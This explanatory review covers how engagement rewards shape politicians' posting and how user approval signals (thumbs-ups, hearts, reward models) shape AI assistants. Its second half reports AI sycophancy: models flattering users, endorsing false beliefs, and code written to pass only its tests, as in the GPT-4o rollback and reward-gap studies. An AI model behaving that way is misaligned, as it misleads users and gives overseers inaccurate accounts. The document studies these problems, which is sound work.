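In *From Attention to Dialogue*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin studied the same American state legislators as in their earlier work on low-credibility posts. They examined about 82,000 tweets in which a legislator retweeted, replied to or mentioned someone on the other side. For each legislator and week, they calculated how much more often these posts overperformed than the legislator's other posts did, then checked what the legislator did the following week.

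Legislators whose cross-party posts had done well mentioned the other side slightly more often, by about 2% for Republicans and 1.3% for Democrats, but did not reply to it more often. Their style also shifted by around 1%. Democrats' mentions contained more subjective and positive language. Republicans' mentions also contained more hedging, more words expressing cause, and fewer links. The researchers found no increase in anger, anxiety or toxicity in replies and mentions, and describe the pattern as a move towards more constructive exchange.

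That description is too favorable, because the study measured style with word lists and counted a post as explanatory if it contained a single causal word. One of its examples of causal language is a claim that coronavirus policies caused nearly three dozen deaths. An example of positive emotion is the headline "Voters Favor Trump over Biden in Hypothetical 2024 Matchup". Democrats also became slightly more toxic after successful cross-party retweets, and Republicans used more angry words as well as more positive ones.

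The two studies tested different rewards, so these results need not contradict the findings on Congress. Frimer and colleagues measured how much better a politician's rude tweets did than the polite ones, while Biswas and Lin compared cross-party posts with all the others, whatever their tone. A legislator whose polite mentions of opponents do well has no reason to become ruder. Biswas and Lin's study therefore cannot show that legislators ignore a reward for rudeness, and they state that they claim no causal effects.

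### Why rudeness pays in one study and costs in another

The studies also disagree about whether rudeness earns attention in the first place.

| Study | Tweets | Comparison | Result for uncivil tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frimer and colleagues | Congress, 2009–2019 | Ruder against politer tweets, allowing for each politician's usual engagement | 10 times the retweets and 8 times the likes, from one end of the scale to the other |
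| Biswas and colleagues | State legislators, 2020–2021 | Paired with similar civil tweets | Less likely to overperform |
| Biswas and Lin | Republican state legislators replying to Democrats | Cross-party posts, controlling for other features of style and topic | 18% more engagement |
| Biswas and Lin | Republican state legislators mentioning Democrats | The same | 21% less engagement |

The tenfold figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it compares a tweet that scores 0 for rudeness with one that scores 100. The average tweet by a member of Congress scored between 10 and 25. If each extra point raises retweets by the same percentage, a tweet that is ten points ruder gets about 26% more retweets.

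Topic probably explains some of the rest, because only the paired comparison removes much of the attention due to topic. But it cannot be the whole explanation. In a preliminary paper, *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) compared tweets that the same member of Congress posted in the same week between 2017 and 2022. Toxic tweets still got about 17% more likes after Motte controlled for topic, sentiment and how strongly the tweet criticised someone.

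The difference between Congress and state legislatures therefore probably matters. A member of Congress who insults an opponent may reach partisans across the country. The median state legislator in these data had 489 followers, many of whom may be local and care more about roads and schools than about a feud. This is a guess, since nobody has applied the same method to both groups.

The split between replies and mentions is harder to explain. A typical Republican reply to a Democrat got one reaction, so an 18% gain there is hardly an incentive. Mentions got a median of five reactions. The corresponding loss for Democrats who were rude in mentions was about 8%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

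### What attention is worth to a politician

A politician might reasonably ignore likes if they bring nothing else. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, the research behind Rovine's article about insults, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) used 2.2 million public statements by members of the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 to look for other benefits. They had a language model identify personal attacks, meaning attacks on someone's character rather than their policies, and compared members who made many with those who made few.

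Members who made more personal attacks got much more coverage. The 25 who attacked most were mentioned on cable news more than the 75 who attacked least combined. Posts on X with a personal attack averaged 606 retweets, compared with 244 for posts that criticised policy. But members who attacked more raised no more or less money than the others, and their personal wealth grew no faster. They won by larger margins, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how safe their districts were.

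The election margins come from November 2022, before any of the statements in the study, so they cannot show how the insults affected votes. Insults could also bring in more money than the donation result suggests, because members might turn to them when they struggle to raise money. Jacob and colleagues call their findings descriptive and warn that they don't know how the same members would have done with a different style.

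Motte's findings are less reassuring. In a large survey of voters, support for a representative was 2.4 percentage points higher among people interviewed in the week after a sharp rise in the representative's toxicity than among those interviewed just before it. Support then fell back. The gain came mainly from voters who already leaned toward the representative, while strong opponents became less likely to vote for the representative. Motte also estimates, very roughly, that the extra likes on a toxic tweet are worth 57 cents in small donations.

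Both could be right, because a lift that lasts a week would hardly show in a comparison of members over two years. Such a lift would win votes only if it came just before an election. Jacob and colleagues found that personal attacks rose sharply in the months before a general election, as though politicians believed something like this.

Few politicians take the chance to get more attention by insulting people. In the same Congress, 65% of members used personal attacks in less than 1% of their communications, and 35 members never did. Motte found that toxic tweets brought extra engagement to members who were usually fairly polite, while the most toxic half gained nothing more from another one. So the members who stood to gain most from an insult mostly refrained, perhaps because they feared for their reputation or disliked insulting people. The members who insulted constantly must have had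 some reason other than the extra likes on each tweet. Marc Jacob, in an article from Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, suggests that they use attacks "as a strategy to become part of the national political debate". That fits the coverage they get, but we can't infer a motive from a correlation between attacks and coverage. Combative members may be people whom television producers like to book anyway.

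### Likes and the wider public

Politicians who judge public opinion by likes will often be wrong. In *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, Heltzel and Laurin (2024) compared 6,135 tweets in which US senators either dismissed their opponents or engaged with them constructively. The dismissive tweets got more likes and retweets. But the researchers also showed senators' tweets to 856 American adults, who, if anything, preferred the constructive ones.

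Heltzel and Laurin found evidence for two reasons why politicians' dismissive tweets get more reactions. First, the people who often react to politicians' tweets are a small and unusual group who prefer the dismissive ones. Second, people who rarely react admit that they would also reward dismissive tweets more, even though they disapprove of them. The second reason is more troubling because it means that getting more ordinary people to react would not fix the problem.

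A tweet that reaches more people can also get more likes even if a smaller share of them approve of it. For example, a polite tweet seen by 10,000 people and liked by 5% of them would get 500 likes, while a rude tweet shared widely enough to reach 100,000 people would get 4,000 even if only 4% liked it. Frimer and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which uncivil tweets had more likes but fewer likes per retweet. In their supplementary experiments, the tweets with more likes were the ones that people liked less, and people retweeted the uncivil ones mostly because they found them entertaining.

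Negative and partisan messages get more positive feedback online, although other evidence suggests that voters disapprove of them. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation*, a study of fourteen years of messages by members of Congress, calls this the "social media feedback mirage". This mismatch may not occur on every subject. Schöll and colleagues treat retweets as a sign of approval, which seems fair for Spanish tweets about gender, since politicians there mostly retweeted members of their own party.

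How much this matters depends on what the politician wants. A senator who wants to please the public and uses engagement counts to judge whether a post did so will become more dismissive by mistake. The same counts are an accurate guide for a politician who only wants attention.

### The missing test for low-credibility posts

No published study appears to test whether politicians post more low-credibility links after such links have brought them attention. The research on rudeness and topics makes it plausible that some would, but only by analogy.

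The closest thing to a direct test is one result in the appendix to *From Attention to Dialogue*. When Republicans' retweets of the other party did well one week, their cross-party retweets contained slightly fewer low-credibility links the next. Biswas and Lin suggest that audiences discourage Republicans from passing on unreliable material. Their data cannot support this, because they measured how well cross-party retweets did overall, without separating out those with low-credibility links. Such links were also very rare, appearing in about 0.3% of cross-party posts. If that rate holds for Republicans' 13,520 cross-party retweets, the result depends on about 40 of them. A retweet's count also belongs to the original post, so it is weak evidence of how the legislator's own followers reacted.

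A better test is difficult mainly because politicians rarely post low-credibility content. Only 0.2% of state legislators' tweets were low-credibility, so a stretch of 50 tweets, the length used in the study of Congress, would contain one about a tenth of the time. On Facebook, where the evidence of a reward is strongest, the Republicans who posted low-credibility links did so about seven times each in two years. If they learned as slowly as the Spanish politicians, seven posts would move their estimate of the reward only about 40% of the way from their first guess to the true value. They would also have to remember the reaction to a post for months. Schöll and colleagues thought that was unrealistic, so they left out politicians who had not tweeted on the subject being studied in the previous month.

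Some evidence suggests that an online audience can change how much officials lie. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the economic output that 292 Chinese city governments reported between 2011 and 2019 with estimates based on satellite images of the cities' lights at night. On average, the governments overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points. After joining the social network WeChat, cities exaggerated less if residents often sued the government or wrote to its message boards, and more if residents rarely did. The researchers attribute the difference to the risk of getting caught. That is a different incentive from wanting to go viral, and Chinese mayors answer more to superiors than to voters.

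A direct test for American legislators is feasible, at least on a small scale. The 40 Republicans who posted low-credibility links on Twitter averaged about seven a month, enough for them to notice how such posts perform. A researcher could exclude retweets, compare how each legislator's low-credibility links performed against their other links on the same topic, and check whether the legislator posted a larger share of low-credibility links in the month after those links did well. Repeating the analysis with another legislator's feedback in place of their own would show whether the news explained the result. Even then, the test would describe 40 unusually committed people, who may be the least likely to stop if their posts got fewer likes.

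## How user approval enters the training of an AI assistant

It is hard to tell whether a legislator has noticed the likes on a post or acted on them. The developer of an AI assistant decides which user reactions to record and how to use them. It can train the model on them, which changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how likely it is to give each response. It can also leave the weights unchanged and use the reactions to choose which of several finished models to release.

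Training on user approval and using it to choose between finished models both favour models that people like, but training usually does so much more strongly. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues updated a model about 10,000 times on batches of 128 examples, picking the best-scoring of four responses each time. That adds up to more than a million small pushes towards responses the reward models scored highly. Choosing between two finished models is a single decision, although a developer who makes many such choices can still end up with a very different assistant.

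### Who approves, and of what

Developers have traditionally relied on paid raters. A rater sees a question, usually someone else's, with two responses, and picks the better one according to the developer's guidelines. The developer then uses these choices to adjust the assistant's weights through RLHF. Han and colleagues object that raters may not want what ordinary users want. That difference could help keep an assistant truthful, because a rater who didn't ask the question is less likely to share any mistaken belief behind it. The guidelines can also require raters to check facts. But a rater who doesn't know the answer may choose the response that sounds more convincing.

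A thumbs-up or a heart comes from the person who asked, who usually sees one response and judges it mid-conversation, without guidelines. Since Meta's users rarely gave hearts, the signal may come from an unusual minority, as likes on senators' tweets do. Developers can use these reactions to train a model or to test it. OpenAI made thumbs ratings a training reward in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and it also counts them when it tries out a new model on users.

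In those trials OpenAI also looks at which of two side-by-side responses users prefer. A developer could train a reward model on these choices, since they have the same form as a paid rater's, but OpenAI lists them among the measures it uses to review a model before release. Unlike a thumbs-up, a side-by-side comparison shows the user an alternative, so someone who would have approved of a wrong answer on its own might notice the mistake when a better answer is next to it.

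Usage figures don't rate individual answers. In an *A/B test*, the developer randomly assigns users to a new model or the old one, then compares how the two groups behave, including how much they use the product. These figures mostly affect which model the developer releases, because it is hard to tell whether one response led a user to return a week later. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict than hearts.

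User approval and retention were correlated. When the share of responses that new users gave hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like a product may tap more hearts and come back more often, so this does not show that more lovable answers bring users back.

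On public leaderboards, volunteers enter a question, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by these votes. The votes don't directly change any model's weights, but they matter if a developer enters several candidate models and releases the highest-ranked one, or trains a model to win such votes.

| Signal | Who judges, and what they see | What it mainly affects | Closest thing on social media |
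|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | A rater, who sees a question and two responses | Weights | None |
| Thumbs and hearts | The user, who usually sees one response | Weights, release or both | A like, given in private |
| Side-by-side choices | The user, who sees two responses | Release, and possibly weights | A like, with a rival post next to it |
| Usage figures | Nobody; the developer counts activity | Release | The size of an audience |
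| Leaderboard votes | A volunteer, who sees two responses from unnamed models | Release and publicity | A public like count for the model as a whole |

When followers share a politician's post, more people see it, but approving an AI answer, for example with a thumbs-up, does not show it to anyone else. The approval affects other people later, if the developer trains on it and the model starts giving them similar answers. One user's approval can then affect the answers strangers get on a different subject, which a like on a tweet does not directly do.

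People probably also reward different things when their ratings are private. Those who like or share a politician's post may be showing their friends which side they are on, which they have no reason to do in a private rating. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons between responses are also a clearer measure of approval than engagement is, but in usage figures an angry user can look the same as a satisfied one.

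### Rewards that check the answer

Developers can also reward a model for correct answers, whether or not anyone likes them. For computer code, they use *unit tests*, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct output. Suppose a user asks for a program that identifies leap years, and the tests include 1900, which was not a leap year. A program that classifies 1900 as a leap year fails, even if the model's explanation is appealing. The same approach works for mathematics problems with a known answer.

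A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. If the tests cover only three years, a model can write a program that works only for those three. This is a different problem from flattery, and a developer can reduce it by adding more tests.

The bigger limitation is that much of what people ask has no such test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria for success, with questions about values that people disagree about. No unit test can check advice on whether to leave a job or forgive a brother. For those questions, developers depend more on human judgement, or on models that imitate it.

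An assistant usually learns from a mixture of these rewards. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's behaviour guidelines, and whether users like it. A response that confirms a user's mistake can therefore score well for approval but still earn less reward overall than a correction, if correctness counts for more. We can't infer much from the fact that a company trains on user feedback unless we also know how much weight the feedback has.

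### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues published the weights they gave to each score when training three versions of a Llama model. All three versions used 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both based on paid raters' comparisons. Each version also gave a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to a score that predicted whether users would react to a response with a heart. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

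| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same person may have written many of them.

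The models mostly became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also said goodbye more often, since messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts used the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes repeated it to users who had not said they were leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

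Training on approval made the assistant quicker to end conversations, which a company that wanted people to keep chatting would probably not want. A developer that rewards approval is therefore not necessarily rewarding time spent.

The heart score also penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give them a heart. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. The score might also penalise corrections that disappoint users, although Han and colleagues did not test this.

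Meta can use the same score to choose between models without training on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live hearts. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that would lower the score, alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. Their paper documents an experiment on live users but doesn't establish that Meta trained the chatbot's standard model on the score.

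### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave all its users a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days. The model was a version of GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024 and to which OpenAI had released five major updates. For an update, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding it was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the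 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable responses. It did not say what the primary signal was.

Several checks before the launch failed to stop the update. The offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on prepared questions without users, generally looked good. The A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

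Some of the staff who talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", did report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

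The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and the test used those ratings as one of its measures. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would therefore have done well in the test. The testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

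#### How much the thumbs signal contributed

OpenAI did not claim to have proved that training on thumbs-up ratings makes models sycophantic, although people often cite this case as proof. It called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also mentioned adjustments to the model's default personality, which could have made it more agreeable even without the thumbs ratings. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, and it reported no such experiment.

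The two statements also differ on how new the practice was. In the first, OpenAI said it regularly used thumbs ratings to teach its models, but in the second it described them as a new signal in this update. The second version surprised Willison because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to select training examples. In that case, earlier models had learned from the ratings with less obvious harm, so the trouble may have come from how much weight OpenAI gave them or how it combined them with other changes.

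In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but be tired of flattery by the twentieth, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. This explanation seems plausible, and it would help explain why a model that did well in a small trial became a problem within days of its release to a service with 500 million weekly users. But some people may never tire of flattery, and measuring their long-term satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

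### What the companies say about feedback and time spent

OpenAI announced changes to its use of feedback soon after the rollback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the new method. It also wrote that it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success.

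According to the same post, OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are a better measure than hours of chatting, because someone whose problem is solved in two minutes may still come back. But they are weak evidence of usefulness, since people also go back to a friend who always agrees with them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these visits, and writes that it hopes the people ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term.

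OpenAI's behaviour guidelines, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), forbid the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or to push paid plans for their own sake. They compare the assistant to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything. In March 2026 OpenAI described the same section as a commitment about its own intentions. It said it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", a phrase that leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

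A rule about the assistant's goals doesn't cover every effect of user approval. A model can become sycophantic without a goal of keeping users or earning money, if agreeable responses score higher in training or if it wins an A/B test because users liked being agreed with. The company's choice of rewards, and of the measures it uses to decide what to release, therefore matters at least as much as what it tells the model to care about.

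OpenAI revised the guidelines again on October 29, 2026, reorganising them around five values. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, emphasises that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think longer, without taking the decision away from the user. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

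In the new guidelines, OpenAI also instructs the model not to give people the answer they seem to want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidelines and is testing new ways to teach the models to follow them. OpenAI's official position in late 2026 is therefore clearly against sycophancy, but the guidelines describe the behavior it wants and don't measure how its models behave.

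OpenAI says the Model Spec describes desired behaviour and deliberately omits details such as the training recipe for a particular behaviour. OpenAI's statements leave open whether thumbs ratings are still a training reward for ChatGPT, how much they would count, and how far a drop in return visits could hold up a release. Outsiders would need those facts to judge how strongly approval shapes the current models.

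In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta named retention, engagement and trust as signals to explore next, and said they would like to optimise for long-term satisfaction. This is a research proposal, not company policy, but it shows more willingness to train on continued use than OpenAI's statements about time spent do.

Practice at these two companies does not show what Anthropic, Google or the makers of companion apps do. Companion apps may have the most to gain from training on approval if their users behave like Meta's, who responded most strongly to the heart-trained models in role-play and companionship. Time spent would also be hardest to interpret on these apps, since a three-hour conversation may be exactly what someone who came for company wanted.

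## How to test whether an approval signal favours false answers

A company that trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings needs to know whether false answers earn more of them than true ones. It can't tell from how often the finished assistant agrees with mistaken users, because models agree for other reasons too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models on factual questions with a wrong answer added, varying who supposedly backed it. The models were swayed by other sources as well as by the user. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often, which flattery cannot easily explain. Agreement can also appear before any training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by comparing copies of three open models from successive stages of training.

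A better test is to measure the reward gap between endorsing the user's mistake and correcting it. Shapira and colleagues worked out what this gap predicts about training, then measured the gap in real reward models.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can. It can't, but a model will sometimes say yes. For the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, this formula gives the change in how often it does so:

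rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z

- g is 1 for a response that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so the average of g is the endorsement rate.
- r is the reward for the response.
- β is the optimisation pressure.
- e^(β × r) is the exponentially weighted reward, the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response before rescaling.
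- Cov is the covariance, calculated over the responses that the starting model gives to this question. It is positive if endorsements tend to have a higher weighted reward than corrections, and negative if they tend to have a lower one.
- Z is the average of e^(β × r) over the same responses. It is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Training therefore makes endorsement more common if and only if endorsement correlates positively with the exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's responses. This holds for any behaviour one can score, such as apologising or writing long answers, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

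If every response either endorses or corrects the belief, the formula becomes simpler:

change in endorsement rate = p × (1 − p) × (E − C) ÷ Z

Here p is the endorsement rate before training, E is the average of e^(β × r) among endorsements, and C is the same average among corrections. Z is now p × E + (1 − p) × C.

Suppose a model endorses the muscle myth 20% of the time, every correction scores 0, and every endorsement scores 0.5. With pressure at 1, E is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and C is 1. Z is then 0.2 × 1.65 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.13. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65 ÷ 1.13, or about 0.09, so the endorsement rate rises from 20% to 29%. The table shows the results at higher pressure, and the results if endorsements instead score 0.5 less than corrections.

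| Optimisation pressure | Endorsement rate, reward gap of +0.5 | Endorsement rate, reward gap of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |

The sign of the gap determines which way training pushes the model, and more pressure moves it further in that direction. The size of the gap means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the pressure. For example, if a reward model scores flattery half a point higher than it otherwise would, training will push towards flattery, but the distance can't be worked out from the half point alone.

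#### Why a model that is sure of its answer hardly moves

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.16 for a model that endorses the belief 20% of the time, but 0.001 for one that does so once in a thousand responses. With a gap of +0.5 and a pressure of 4, the first model goes from 20% to 65%, and the second from 0.1% to 0.7%. Training on approval should therefore do the most damage on questions that the starting model answers inconsistently.

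This protection has limits, since at a pressure of 20 the same gap would raise the second model's rate from 0.1% to 96%. The factor also means that a developer can't rely on a reward that favours true answers to fix an error that the model almost always makes. If a model endorses a false belief 99.9% of the time, a reward that favours corrections by half a point lowers that rate only to 99.3% at a pressure of 4.

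#### When the average gap points the wrong way

In the table, all endorsements share one score and all corrections share another. When scores vary within each group and the pressure is strong, a few very high scores can reverse the effect of training. Shapira and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 99 corrections out of 100 score 0 and the last one, perhaps an unusually well-written explanation, scores 5. Endorsements score 0.95 more on average. At a pressure of 0.5, training raises the endorsement rate from 20% to 27%. At a pressure of 2, the rate falls below 1%, because the trained model gives the correction that scores 5 almost every time.

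A tester should compare the highest-scoring true and false answers as well as the averages, especially if the developer trains hard on the reward.

### What public reward models favour

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from published collections, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. They made the user seem mistaken by having the user either suggest a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenge an answer the assistant had already given ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?").

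For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models trained on people's choices between responses then scored all 128. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the reward gap for that prompt.

The three reward models scored agreement higher than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so they favoured correction on most. The share favouring agreement was similar across models and question collections, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

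Training on these rewards can make a model less truthful overall even when they favour the truth on most prompts, because the size of the reward gaps also matters. Suppose agreeing with the user's mistake scores 1 point more than correcting it on 35% of prompts and 0.2 points less on the other 65%, and the model starts out endorsing the mistake 20% of the time in both groups. At a pressure of 2, the rate rises to 65% in the first group and falls to 14% in the second, so the overall rate rises from 20% to 32%.

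The 30–40% figure is also rough. An instruction to support the user may produce warmer or more confident writing, and a reward model might score that style highly whether or not the answer is true. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real mistake. In one published example, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

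Their reward models were small, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and AI companies often use much larger ones that outsiders can't test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer public reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time, and still found sycophancy. Removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal calculations could reduce a bias about the length of answers, but sycophancy resisted this kind of repair. These models also had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in a leading company's reward model remains unknown.

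#### Choosing the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher. A different language model wrote several responses to each prompt, without any instruction to agree or correct, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. This is *best-of-N* selection, where N is the number of responses per prompt.

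As N grew, the winning response endorsed the user's mistake more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second, as the theory predicts. The effect can be large. Suppose a model endorses a mistake 20% of the time. If every endorsement outscores every correction, the best of four responses is an endorsement unless all four are corrections, so it is an endorsement 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If every correction outscores every endorsement, the best of four is an endorsement only when all four are, which happens about once in 600 tries. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so in these extreme cases a small difference in scores has the same effect as a large one.

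The check shows that the staged responses were a good enough guide to how the reward model would score ordinary ones. It is not independent evidence of what people like, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners.

Using a reward model to select responses can also make feedback less honest. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a model for feedback on poems and told it whether the user liked them. They then used an open reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses. As the number of responses grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion. Subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward reversed this trend. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty from their theory.

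### Mixed results at Anthropic

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found signs of a reward for agreement in 15,000 pairs of responses from data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. Human raters had chosen the response they preferred in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

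Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a response's chances of winning by more than about six percentage points. Because these raters rewarded both agreement and truth, the data do not show which they would choose when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against two corrections, one that only told the user they were wrong and one that also explained the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, and the split was nearly even only on the hardest misconceptions,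 where the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time.

Much of the apparent reward for falsehood may therefore be a reward for more detailed answers. Anyone measuring a reward gap needs to compare endorsements with equally detailed corrections, or differences in writing effort will affect the result. The comparison also gave false answers an advantage, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 responses agreeing with each misconception and kept the one that scored highest on a similar reward model.

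People showed much the same pattern. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Although they were judging a stranger's mistake, as paid raters usually do, some still chose a convincing falsehood when they didn't know the answer.

Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model. The chosen responses were less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested, or to accept a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. Selection worked better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. So the original reward favoured truth on average in these tests, but less than it could have. Training Claude 2 on the reward had different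 effects from selection, and some forms of sycophancy increased.

They also instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response still failed to refute the user about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful response. The difference reflects the weakness of the reward model. The remaining 25% presumably reflects the starting model, which in those cases never produced a truthful response for the judge to choose, so p × (1 − p) was at or near zero.

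#### Why a majority vote is not a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that training a model on people's choices won't necessarily make it more sycophantic, even if a poll shows that most of them prefer the agreeable answer. Differences in score represent odds, so a response that almost always loses gets a very low score.

Suppose 90% of the endorsements a model writes beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.1 points below that of the corrections. With weak optimisation pressure, training on these choices would make endorsement slightly less common. The researcher therefore needs the average difference in scores, because the win rate can favour endorsements even when the average score favours corrections.

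The bias towards agreement may also depend on who judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is strongest when the judge is the person who asked the question, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier signal than a paid rater's choice, and results from crowd workers understate the bias.

### What people reward when they talk to the assistant themselves

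Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested conditions closer to those of an ordinary user. They made four assistants from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its standing instructions. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to disagree respectfully where it found a problem. The default assistant had no special instructions. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

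They first tested the assistants without human participants. All four answered between 53% and 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but their results differed when a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to TruthfulQA questions. The accuracy-first assistant ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

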